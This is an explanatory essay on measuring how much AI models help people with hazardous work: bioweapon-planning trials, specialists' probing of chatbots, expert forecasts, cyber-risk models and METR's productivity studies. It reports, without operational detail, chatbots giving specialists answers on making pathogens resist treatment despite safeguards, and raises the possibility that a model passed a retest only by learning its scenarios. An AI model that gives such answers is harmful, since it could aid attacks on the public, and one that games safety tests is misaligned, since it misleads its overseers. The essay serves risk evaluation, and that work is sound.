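The comparison between the two days can't separate the model's help from the benefit of more time, because nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model. Also requiring an improvement in plans written from scratch reduces the chance of mistaking the effect of extra time alone for material uplift.

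Amazon's result for biology does not contradict Anthropic's, because the companies tested different models with different tasks and participants, and Amazon's rule was stricter. But Amazon's result shows that a large improvement in plans written with one developer's model does not guarantee a similar improvement with another's.

### How far to trust the grades

Grading a plan involves more judgement than counting living cells. In RAND's exercise, the specialists grading the plans broadly agreed from the start, but their discussion still lowered the average score by more than half a point, over twice the difference between teams with and without a chatbot. Anthropic says that scoring for a separate set of 33 questions about biological weapons had low reliability because people marked the answers.

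In Amazon's exercise, a one-point improvement on an 11-point scale was enough to count as material, yet two specialists' scores for the same plan could differ by almost three points before Gupta and colleagues brought in another specialist. Averaging over dozens of plans removes much of this noise, but it would not remove a bias that the graders share, such as a preference for fluent, detailed writing. Hiding who used the model helps, but a grader may still recognise a chatbot's style.

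A plan can also look workable to an expert and fail in the laboratory, as did most of the DNA assembly plans that looked workable in Active Site's trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls written trials "imperfect proxies" for this reason. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think, though such a small pilot using basic protocols is weak evidence about harder tasks.

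Grading plans can also underestimate the danger. A participant hands in a plan after a few days, errors included, but an attacker who tried to follow it might find and correct an error. Some critical errors would be easy to notice and others would not, so the number of errors alone does not show how far a plan is from working.

Anthropic presents its 2025 results as an update to RAND's, because models had improved so much in the meantime. Better models probably explain part of the change, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, used different participants and graded a different kind of plan, so the two exercises cannot show how much.

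Both companies tested their own models. Anthropic reduced the conflict of interest by using outside graders, but it still chose the tasks and thresholds. It also shares some results only with its testing partners because it considers them too sensitive to publish. Amazon trained its model to fix the weaknesses the exercise found, tested it again by the same criteria, and reported that it passed. If the second test used the same scenarios, passing it may show only that the model had learned to handle those scenarios safely.

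A developer's interest doesn't always lead it to play down danger. Anthropic's results for Opus 4 are more believable than reassuring results would have been, because they counted against releasing the model without stronger safeguards. Still, an outside team with access to the model and the graded plans could check much more than someone reading only the system card.

### A specialist alone with a chatbot

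In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that several specialists who test chatbots for AI companies had received detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised the article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and identified a weakness in a major transit system. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning.

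Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Relman said the company whose chatbot he tested had added safeguards afterwards, but he considered them insufficient.

A complete and authentic transcript proves that a particular chatbot produced a particular answer. One such transcript refutes the claim that the safeguards always block such answers. It cannot show how often they fail, because calculating that requires knowing how many attempts the specialist made and how many the chatbot refused.

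A transcript also doesn't show that the answer is correct. Relman is well qualified to judge the microbiology, but judging a weakness in a transit system takes different expertise. In RAND's chat logs, for example, one chatbot gave advice on evading drone restrictions that confused small consumer drones with military aircraft. A reader who knew nothing about drones could have found that answer alarming too.

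The companies' reply only partly answers the separate question of whether the information is new to the user. Mouton and colleagues examined the most troubling answers in their logs and found that similar material was already online. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found dangerous information with ordinary searches. These findings support the companies, but public information can still be hard for a beginner to find, understand or put together. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial did far better with AI than with the web alone.

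The person who receives the answer must also be able to use it. OpenAI found that its experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than its students did. A microbiology professor's conversation with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner would obtain, and even weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it. It may be better evidence of the risk from other experts. Relman's remark suggests that the chatbot gave him ideas he had not considered, although he cannot know whether he would have thought of them later.

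Developers have tried to make this kind of probing more systematic. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. A shared scale makes the ratings easier to compare, but they are still opinions about what the model added because there was no control group.

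Several of these specialists thought the model helped most in areas the user knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. Specialists who praise an answer on an unfamiliar subject may, like novices, have missed its errors.

### When nobody can publish the evidence

Specialists cannot responsibly publish the most worrying transcripts, so neither they nor the companies can settle in public whether the answers were dangerous. Newspaper readers have to rely on a description chosen by someone who found the answer alarming and on a company's assurance that it was harmless. The specialists have professional reasons to draw attention to biological threats, and the companies have products to protect. Esvelt's transcripts have at least some corroboration, since SFist reports that other researchers confirmed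 his account.

Governments can review such material in confidence, but secrecy may then also limit what the developer learns. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results, so outsiders know that testing took place but cannot judge how well it was done.

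Confidential review can do more than confirm that a transcript is real. Other specialists could check the answer's accuracy without knowing who obtained it, and researchers could ask people using only the web to find the same information in the same amount of time. Researchers could also repeat the specialist's questions many times to see how often the chatbot answers similarly. These checks would not require publishing the dangerous details.

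Individual probing is most useful at this early stage, as a source of hypotheses, because a specialist can follow up on unexpected answers in a way that a benchmark's fixed questions don't allow. The panel that tested Mythos Preview noticed that the model tended to elaborate on a flawed idea instead of challenging it. Graders in the separate trial of catastrophic plans then found the same weakness in work by other people. That agreement is better evidence than either group's impression alone, and a later trial could measure how often novices make such errors by following the model.

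## How well do experts estimate uplift?

Some of the most important questions about uplift will never be tested in a trial. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, and they cannot have a state's intelligence service withhold an AI system from half its hackers. A trial also covers only existing models, and its results often appear long after those models are released. Developers and governments therefore ask specialists for their judgment, sometimes through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent.

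An expert's estimate of uplift is testimony about an outcome the expert has not observed. It can still be useful, but the listener needs a way to check whether the expert is good at making such estimates.

### A structured procedure

In the Delphi method, panel members answer a question privately, see how the others answered, and then answer again. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, lists reduced social pressure as one of the method's main strengths. A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion between the two rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

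The organisers start by writing a question whose answer can be checked, such as "Out of 100 adults with no laboratory training, how many will complete this task in eight weeks with this model?" A question like "Will chatbots help beginners in the lab?" is too vague. Asking for a number of people also avoids some of the confusion that percentages cause.

Each expert then answers privately, giving the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they set them. The stated confidence can be checked over many questions. If an expert is 70% sure of each of ten ranges, about seven should contain the truth. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after this round, since people also anchor on any figures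 they are given.

Next, the experts see each other's estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion of their reasons. They may discover that they read the question differently, or that one of them knows of a relevant study. The discussion is not meant to produce agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, for example by averaging them.

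### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average of experts' estimates gives the worst expert as much weight as the best. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the organisers already know. It gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they claim (calibration) and, among those, to experts whose ranges are narrower (informativeness).

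In a simplified example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer. Anna's ranges contain nine of the ten answers and Ben's contain five. Each person's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance do at least as badly as they did.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers inside the range | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
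| Calibration score | 0.65 | 0.0016 |
| Informativeness score | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the scores | 0.65 | 0.0033 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Estimated risk ratio for a new AI system | 1.5 | 4 |

A simple average of their estimates would be 2.75, but the weighted average is about 1.5. Ben's ranges are narrower, but this hardly helps him because they are so often wrong. (The full method also checks where in each range the answers fall, and combines whole probability distributions instead of single numbers.)

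Organisers can't rely on credentials alone to choose experts. Hemming and colleagues cite research that could not predict which conservation experts would be reliable. But in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, past accuracy on similar questions did identify the most valuable experts.

Cooke's method is hard to apply to uplift because suitable test questions are hard to find. They need to resemble the question of interest, and hardly anyone has measured uplift well enough to supply the answers. Active Site's laboratory trial supplied a few.

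### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The main question was how many novices in each arm would complete the three core tasks.

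| Source | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Risk ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | 21.6 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 10 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

(The ratios for the respondents divide one median by another, so they may not match the ratio that any one person expected. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups.)

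Respondents predicted a ratio of 2.25, and the trial estimated 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes 2.25, so the trial was too imprecise to show that the prediction was wrong.

The forecast for the AI arm was more clearly wrong than the forecast for the internet-only arm. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded, which implies a true completion rate between about 2% and 13%, well below the predicted 27%. The interval for the internet-only arm is about 3% to 14%, so the forecast of 12% could have been right. The predicted gap of 15 percentage points is also hard to defend, because the trial's interval for the gap runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet-only arm to 7 points in favour of AI. Respondents therefore expected too many extra successes from AI, even if the ratio they expected was not far off.

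Virologists know the laboratory work best, but they made the largest errors in both arms. Their implied ratio of 1.33 was still the closest to the observed one, so they seem mainly to have overestimated beginners, both with and without AI, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

The ranking of the groups is uncertain, however, because none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how much the ranking depended on chance, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest in just over three quarters of the samples. A ranking by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial is consistent with that order, since the best 15 respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

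The trial team had designed the tasks, consulted experts and run pilots, yet its planning figures were even higher than the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. However, beginners did better at cell culture than the team had expected.

### From a trial result to a risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

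Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Small changes are reasonable because the trial tested one kind of help for one kind of person, and the question also included accidents.

If a later trial found a larger uplift, with success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, respondents' median estimate would rise to 0.7%. These answers show how much importance respondents give to a trial, and stating them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. They don't show that the risk would double, and no one is likely to find out whether it would. Even if the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, such an outbreak would happen only about once in 333 years, so one year without an outbreak would tell us almost nothing about whether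 0.3% was a better estimate than 0.2%.

### When experts expected too little

An earlier study found the opposite error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

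The same experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. AI already could, but when the institute surveyed the 77 people about the Active Site trial later that year, their median estimate was still 0.3% rather than 1.5%. Their question was also broader, because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

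This is a reason to distrust the fivefold increase, but it does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, since the panels were not the same. When people imagine an ability they think is years away, they may also imagine other changes coming with it, such as AI systems that can guide a beginner through every step. When the ability arrives without those changes, the danger looks smaller than it did in the hypothetical question.

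### Too slow on tests, too fast on people

AI did well on a benchmark years earlier than these experts expected, but it helped people in the laboratory less than respondents in the later survey expected. These errors are compatible because benchmark performance and help in the laboratory depend on different things.

Experts may judge a benchmark question's difficulty by how hard it is for a person, but a model can learn from text how to answer questions that take a virologist years of training. Passing a benchmark requires only that the model improve, while the success of a laboratory project also depends on what the novice does with the model's advice.

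It's also easy to be too optimistic about a project with several stages, because one very hard stage is enough to make the overall success rate low. A forecast that 27% of people will complete three independent tasks amounts to expecting about 65% to succeed at each one (0.65³ ≈ 0.27), which sounds reasonable. In the AI arm, slightly more than 65% succeeded at cell culture, but fewer than one in five succeeded at DNA assembly or at virus production.

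The benchmark results may have contributed to the later error. By the time of the Active Site survey, models were beating virologists on written questions, and respondents may have assumed that this performance would carry over to the laboratory. METR's essay says the Active Site trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. The trial by Zhang and colleagues did find that AI helped novices a great deal, but the tasks were done at a computer.

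This explanation fits the evidence, which consists of one benchmark milestone and one laboratory trial. That is too little to assume that experts will always make the same two errors, or to correct their next forecast by a fixed amount.

### Expert estimates in models of cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, researchers have used expert estimates to turn benchmark scores into estimates of risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the research organisation SaferAI. The researchers asked specialists about one step in an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malicious software. They told the specialists that a criminal group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five security puzzles in order of difficulty and asked,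 for each one, how often the group would succeed with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

The specialists estimated a success rate of 30% to 35% with the models then available, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven people answered every question, and the team dropped the answers of two participants who had misunderstood the questions.

The specialists worked in two groups, which saw the same material but reached different conclusions. For the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of building malicious software, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

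Discussion also moved people's estimates closer to those of their own group. One member of the worried group raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing that the others had said 55% and 60%. That person may have heard a good argument, but a member of the other group would have heard a different one. If the team had run only one group, the close agreement within it would have looked like strong evidence.

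A larger project followed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they estimated the yearly damage by multiplying four quantities:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

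They estimated these quantities first for a scenario without AI, using published data and expert review, and then for scenarios with AI systems that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. A computer drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total was. This method makes the assumptions explicit, so a critic can object to a particular number instead of a general impression. But errors multiply along with the quantities, so someone who overestimates each of the four by 50% overestimates the damage about fivefold.

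The estimates with AI draw on few human specialists. The team approached 43, and the nine who took part covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five invented experts, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

The team could compare people with the simulated experts only on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increases in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the people did, which is not surprising, since all five were the same model with different instructions.

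The project estimated that current AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but this is less informative than it sounds because the team included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two decreases are also doubtful, because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing some very high values. The models leave out any new defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI system.

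Murray and colleagues acknowledge the central problem that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an increase in any of the four quantities. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Even that use needs care, because some differences between scenarios may come from how the simulated experts answered.

### When an estimate is evidence

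An expert's estimate is evidence when it depends on something the expert knows and the listener does not. A laboratory instructor who has watched hundreds of beginners can say how many contaminate their cells in the first week, which helps to estimate the success rate without AI. The same instructor may have no special knowledge of how much a new chatbot would change that success rate. It therefore helps to ask experts separately for the success rates with and without AI, as the Active Site survey did.

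An expert's estimate deserves more weight if the expert has done well on similar questions. Accuracy on benchmark forecasts is weak evidence that an expert can predict what novices will do in a laboratory, and the reverse is probably also true. METR's essay recommends registering predictions before a trial, which also builds the track record that Cooke's method requires.

Adding more experts helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If everyone's errors are about equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then the average of n people is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

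n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the errors of 77 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about two independent experts. Experts who have all read the same benchmark report and assume that high scores mean useful help could easily have errors this closely related. Their agreement would then reflect the shared assumption, and a larger panel would make the estimate more precise without testing that assumption. The two groups in the SaferAI pilot illustrate a way to look for this problem. Organisers can divide a panel, keep the groups apart, and ask each group which assumption would change its answer most if it were false.

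Shared evidence, like a shared assumption, can make experts' forecasts cluster. After learning the Active Site results and seeing each other's forecasts, respondents predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. Chance alone could easily move the result of such a trial by three points in either direction. The forecasters had all just seen the same figure of 5.2%, and they did not yet have the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND researchers, which gives some reason to think newer models could help novices more.

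## Can users tell how much an AI system helped them?

An expert who forecasts uplift has to imagine people working with an AI system, whereas users have done the work themselves. Users cannot observe what would have happened without the system, but someone who has done similar work with and without it might estimate this well. METR, the nonprofit that published the essay on trial costs, tested this with software developers, and the developers' estimates were badly wrong.

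### What developers believed and what they did

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

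Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

These developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

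The developers also self-reported the "actual" times. But they only had to report how long each task took, not estimate how much difference AI made, because random assignment provided the comparison. The team also compared some of the reported times with screen recordings.

According to METR, this is the only study that has both surveyed people about their gains from AI and measured those gains in a field experiment. It shows that experienced users can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders them. Because it included only 16 developers, it is much weaker evidence about how wrong users usually are.

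### Does this apply to hazardous tasks?

Claims like "AI saved me an hour" and "AI got me through the lab work" compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. The developers were unusually well placed to make that comparison because they had done similar tasks without AI during the same months. A novice who has never worked in a laboratory without a chatbot has much less experience to base it on.

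The analogy is weaker in other ways. A developer may not notice that a task took 19% longer, but someone who completes a task that normally requires years of training has good reason to think the AI system helped. The trial also measured time, whereas the main concern with hazardous tasks is whether people succeed at all.

Novices also face unfamiliar work, where AI may be more useful. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer using a feature for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours, though this is another self-report. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt users' estimates of uplift, but it provides little evidence of how much AI would help a novice make a pathogen.

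### A second trial, spoiled by its participants' preferences

The finding that AI slowed developers down may already be out of date. METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, and METR considers both unreliable. It still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

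The trial went wrong because people did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total time by 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured reduction falls to about 17%.

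METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This conclusion depends partly on developers' beliefs about which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt those beliefs. But people can overestimate AI's average benefit and still know roughly where it is most useful. And even if the developer who claimed two hours instead of 20 was wrong by the same factor as the developers in the first trial, AI would still make those tasks almost seven times as fast.

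METR learned from interviews and surveys that developers had chosen not to submit some tasks. It could not have learned this from the recorded times, because those tasks left no data. The developers may have been unreliable at estimating their own speed-up, but they could still say which tasks they had held back and why.

### Faster work is not always more valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much value they produced with AI compared to without it, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded.

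AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because it changes what they choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so this person appears to work almost four times as fast. But they would probably never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth little. A user with a hazardous aim could similarly produce many plans and summaries in a week without getting much closer to a working product.

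The wording mattered even when METR expected two questions to give matching answers. One asked how long respondents would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and the other asked what fraction of the value they could have produced without it. Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say they could have produced half its value in one month. The two sets of answers did not match well, which suggests that many people had no stable estimate in mind and worked one out when asked.

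METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work by two, and is confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought "more output" described this better than "more value". It had too little information to judge the last two. These cases are weak evidence about typical respondents, since the most extreme claims are the most likely to be exaggerated.

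METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too sceptical. Their work may also benefit less from AI. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

The results also depend on who replied. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Suppose half of all workers produce three times as much value with AI and half gain nothing, so the true average is 2. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, three quarters of the replies come from people who gained, and the survey average is 2.5 even if everyone answers accurately.

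Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have. But most of the experiments are older than the surveys, so better AI tools may explain part of the difference.

### What novices in the laboratory thought

Active Site's trial involved work closer to a hazardous task. In weeks 2 and 8, Hong and colleagues asked participants how AI affected their chance of success, their speed and the number of attempts they needed. Participants in the AI arm rated how much the models had helped, and those in the internet-only arm rated how much the models would have helped.

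Over those six weeks, the AI arm's opinion of the models fell, even though it had access to newer models by week 8 than in week 2. The internet-only arm's opinion rose. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the AI arm was reacting to the models' limitations and not just to the difficulty of the tasks.

The AI arm's view thus moved closer to the trial's main result, that AI had no significant effect on completing the core tasks, while the internet-only arm's view moved further from it. Someone stuck without a chatbot can easily imagine that it would have given the right answer, and never gets to check. Still, the AI arm may have become too pessimistic, because AI probably did help with cell culture. The change also shows that survey timing matters, since the same people would have given a more favourable account in week 2 than in week 8.

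In exit surveys, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Only those in the AI arm could compare YouTube with AI models from experience in the trial, and they used models from three companies. YouTube could have ranked first among them even if most had found an AI model more helpful. For example, if 60% had chosen a model, split evenly among three, and the other 40% had chosen YouTube, each model would have received only 20%.

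A resource can also be very helpful without explaining any difference between the arms. Participants in both arms could watch YouTube, so it would not count towards the measured uplift from AI even if nobody could have learned cell culture without it. Users who call a chatbot "the most helpful thing I used" are ranking their resources. Uplift depends on how well they would have done without the chatbot, and they might have done almost as well with the next resource on the list.

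Nor can an investigator infer uplift from a long chat history, since heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

### Why people misjudge the help they get

In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, who co-authored the trial, why the developers had misjudged AI's effect. Rush said that his team's work "does not fully speak to" this. Other research suggests some reasons.

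People can misjudge how a task went with an AI system's help, as well as how it would have gone without that help, which they never see. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as arithmetic and naming Olympic medallists. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either with a chatbot or alone.

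| | Average predicted time (seconds) | Average actual time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The predictions for working alone were close, but working with AI took about twice as long as people expected. They may have thought mainly about how quickly a chatbot answers and overlooked the time spent writing a prompt and reading the reply. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on the easier tasks people were slower with AI.

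The people who made these predictions had not just done the tasks, so experience might have corrected their predictions. In another of these studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone. Those who had used AI were then less likely to think that similar tasks would be quicker to do alone, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group. A few minutes of experience therefore made people's beliefs less accurate, whereas people in Active Site's trial lost confidence in AI over several weeks. This may be because laboratory work gives feedback that is hard to ignore, such as dead cells, while people who do a quick task can't see how long it would have taken another way.

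People may also mistake ease for progress, but how easy work feels is a poor guide to how fast it is going. In a study by Yu and colleagues, participants assigned to use AI reported less mental effort than those who worked alone (1.74 versus 2.36 on a seven-point scale) but saved little or no time. In METR's first trial, some developers said that AI made the work feel easier, though others noticed no difference. Afterwards, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps with good reason, since less tiring work is worth something even if it takes longer.

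Early progress can also mislead users about how much an AI system helped them. In Active Site's DNA assembly task, people in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than people in the internet-only arm, but they were no quicker to request the right materials. Someone who had a list of materials days before the others would reasonably have felt ahead, even if the list was wrong.

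Novices are especially likely to miss such errors. According to the reanalysis of the trial's notebooks, about half of those who requested materials were following a plan that could not work. METR's developers were much better placed to spot mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of code that AI wrote. Even with their knowledge, they misjudged AI's overall effect, so a novice who cannot recognise a bad suggestion is unlikely to do better.

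Relying on AI may make its mistakes harder to spot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which junior engineers with AI finished slightly faster but scored much lower on a test of how well they understood the work. The review also cites a survey commissioned by a software vendor, in which 92% of more than 200 technology leaders were confident that AI-written code was ready for use, but 81% said it had caused more problems with their live software.

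People's estimates of how much they use AI can be wrong too. In Yu and colleagues' study, one group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of tasks, but another group, who could choose whether to use it, did so for 47%. This compares one group's predictions with another's behaviour, so it does not show that people misremember their past use. It is still a reason to check the chat log before accepting someone's claim that they "hardly used" a chatbot.

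### When a developer surveys its own staff

AI companies have used similar self-reports to help judge how close their models are to a capability threshold. The clearest examples concern AI research, where companies watch for models that could greatly speed up the development of more powerful ones. According to METR, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 include staff surveys with fewer than 20 respondents, and its card for Mythos includes a Slack poll of 130 people.

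Small samples can easily miss a minority view. If a company asked 18 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all said no, as many as 15% of all staff might still say yes. A larger sample is less likely to miss that minority, but it does not correct a mistake that most employees share.

METR's main criticism is that Anthropic's surveys focused on speed. Employees may have included tasks they took on only because AI made them quick, like the website in the earlier example. METR recommends asking instead how much AI has increased the value of employees' work, and putting that question to managers or productivity researchers. Managers can compare the output of many people, but they also have to guess what those people would have produced without AI.

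There is still a good case for surveying staff. METR notes that surveys are cheap, easy to run inside a company, and able to cover questions that are hard to study otherwise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes staff surveys among its proposed measures and suggests comparing teams, for example to see whether AI is speeding up work on new capabilities more than work on safety. Such comparisons can be useful even if the absolute figures are wrong, provided that all teams exaggerate by about the same amount. Comparisons over time can also be useful if the amount of exaggeration stays about the same. However, some of the proposed questions ask employees to estimate their percentage speed-up or the hours AI saves them each week, and METR's first trial gives most reason to doubt these kinds of estimate.

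A later investigation shows how much the choice of measure matters. In November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of research into Anthropic's use of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. But METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

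Both figures could be right, because one describes individuals' productivity and the other describes the pace of the models' improvement. If half of the work needed to improve a model became 12 times as fast and the other half did not change, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8. The staff's figure could still be too high, but the gap does not prove that they exaggerated about sixfold.

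The difference matters for Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. The benchmark estimate is better evidence of such a crossing than the staff polls, because it concerns the pace of progress. The polls can still suggest where the acceleration comes from, if employees say which parts of their work AI has taken over.

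Staff opinions about how much AI helps with weapons would have the same weaknesses, and they also wouldn't be based on experience. Employees use AI for research every day and see some of the results, but none of them should be making pathogens, so they would have to imagine both the user and the outcome, as the specialists did when they rated Mythos Preview.

### What to ask, and how to check the answers

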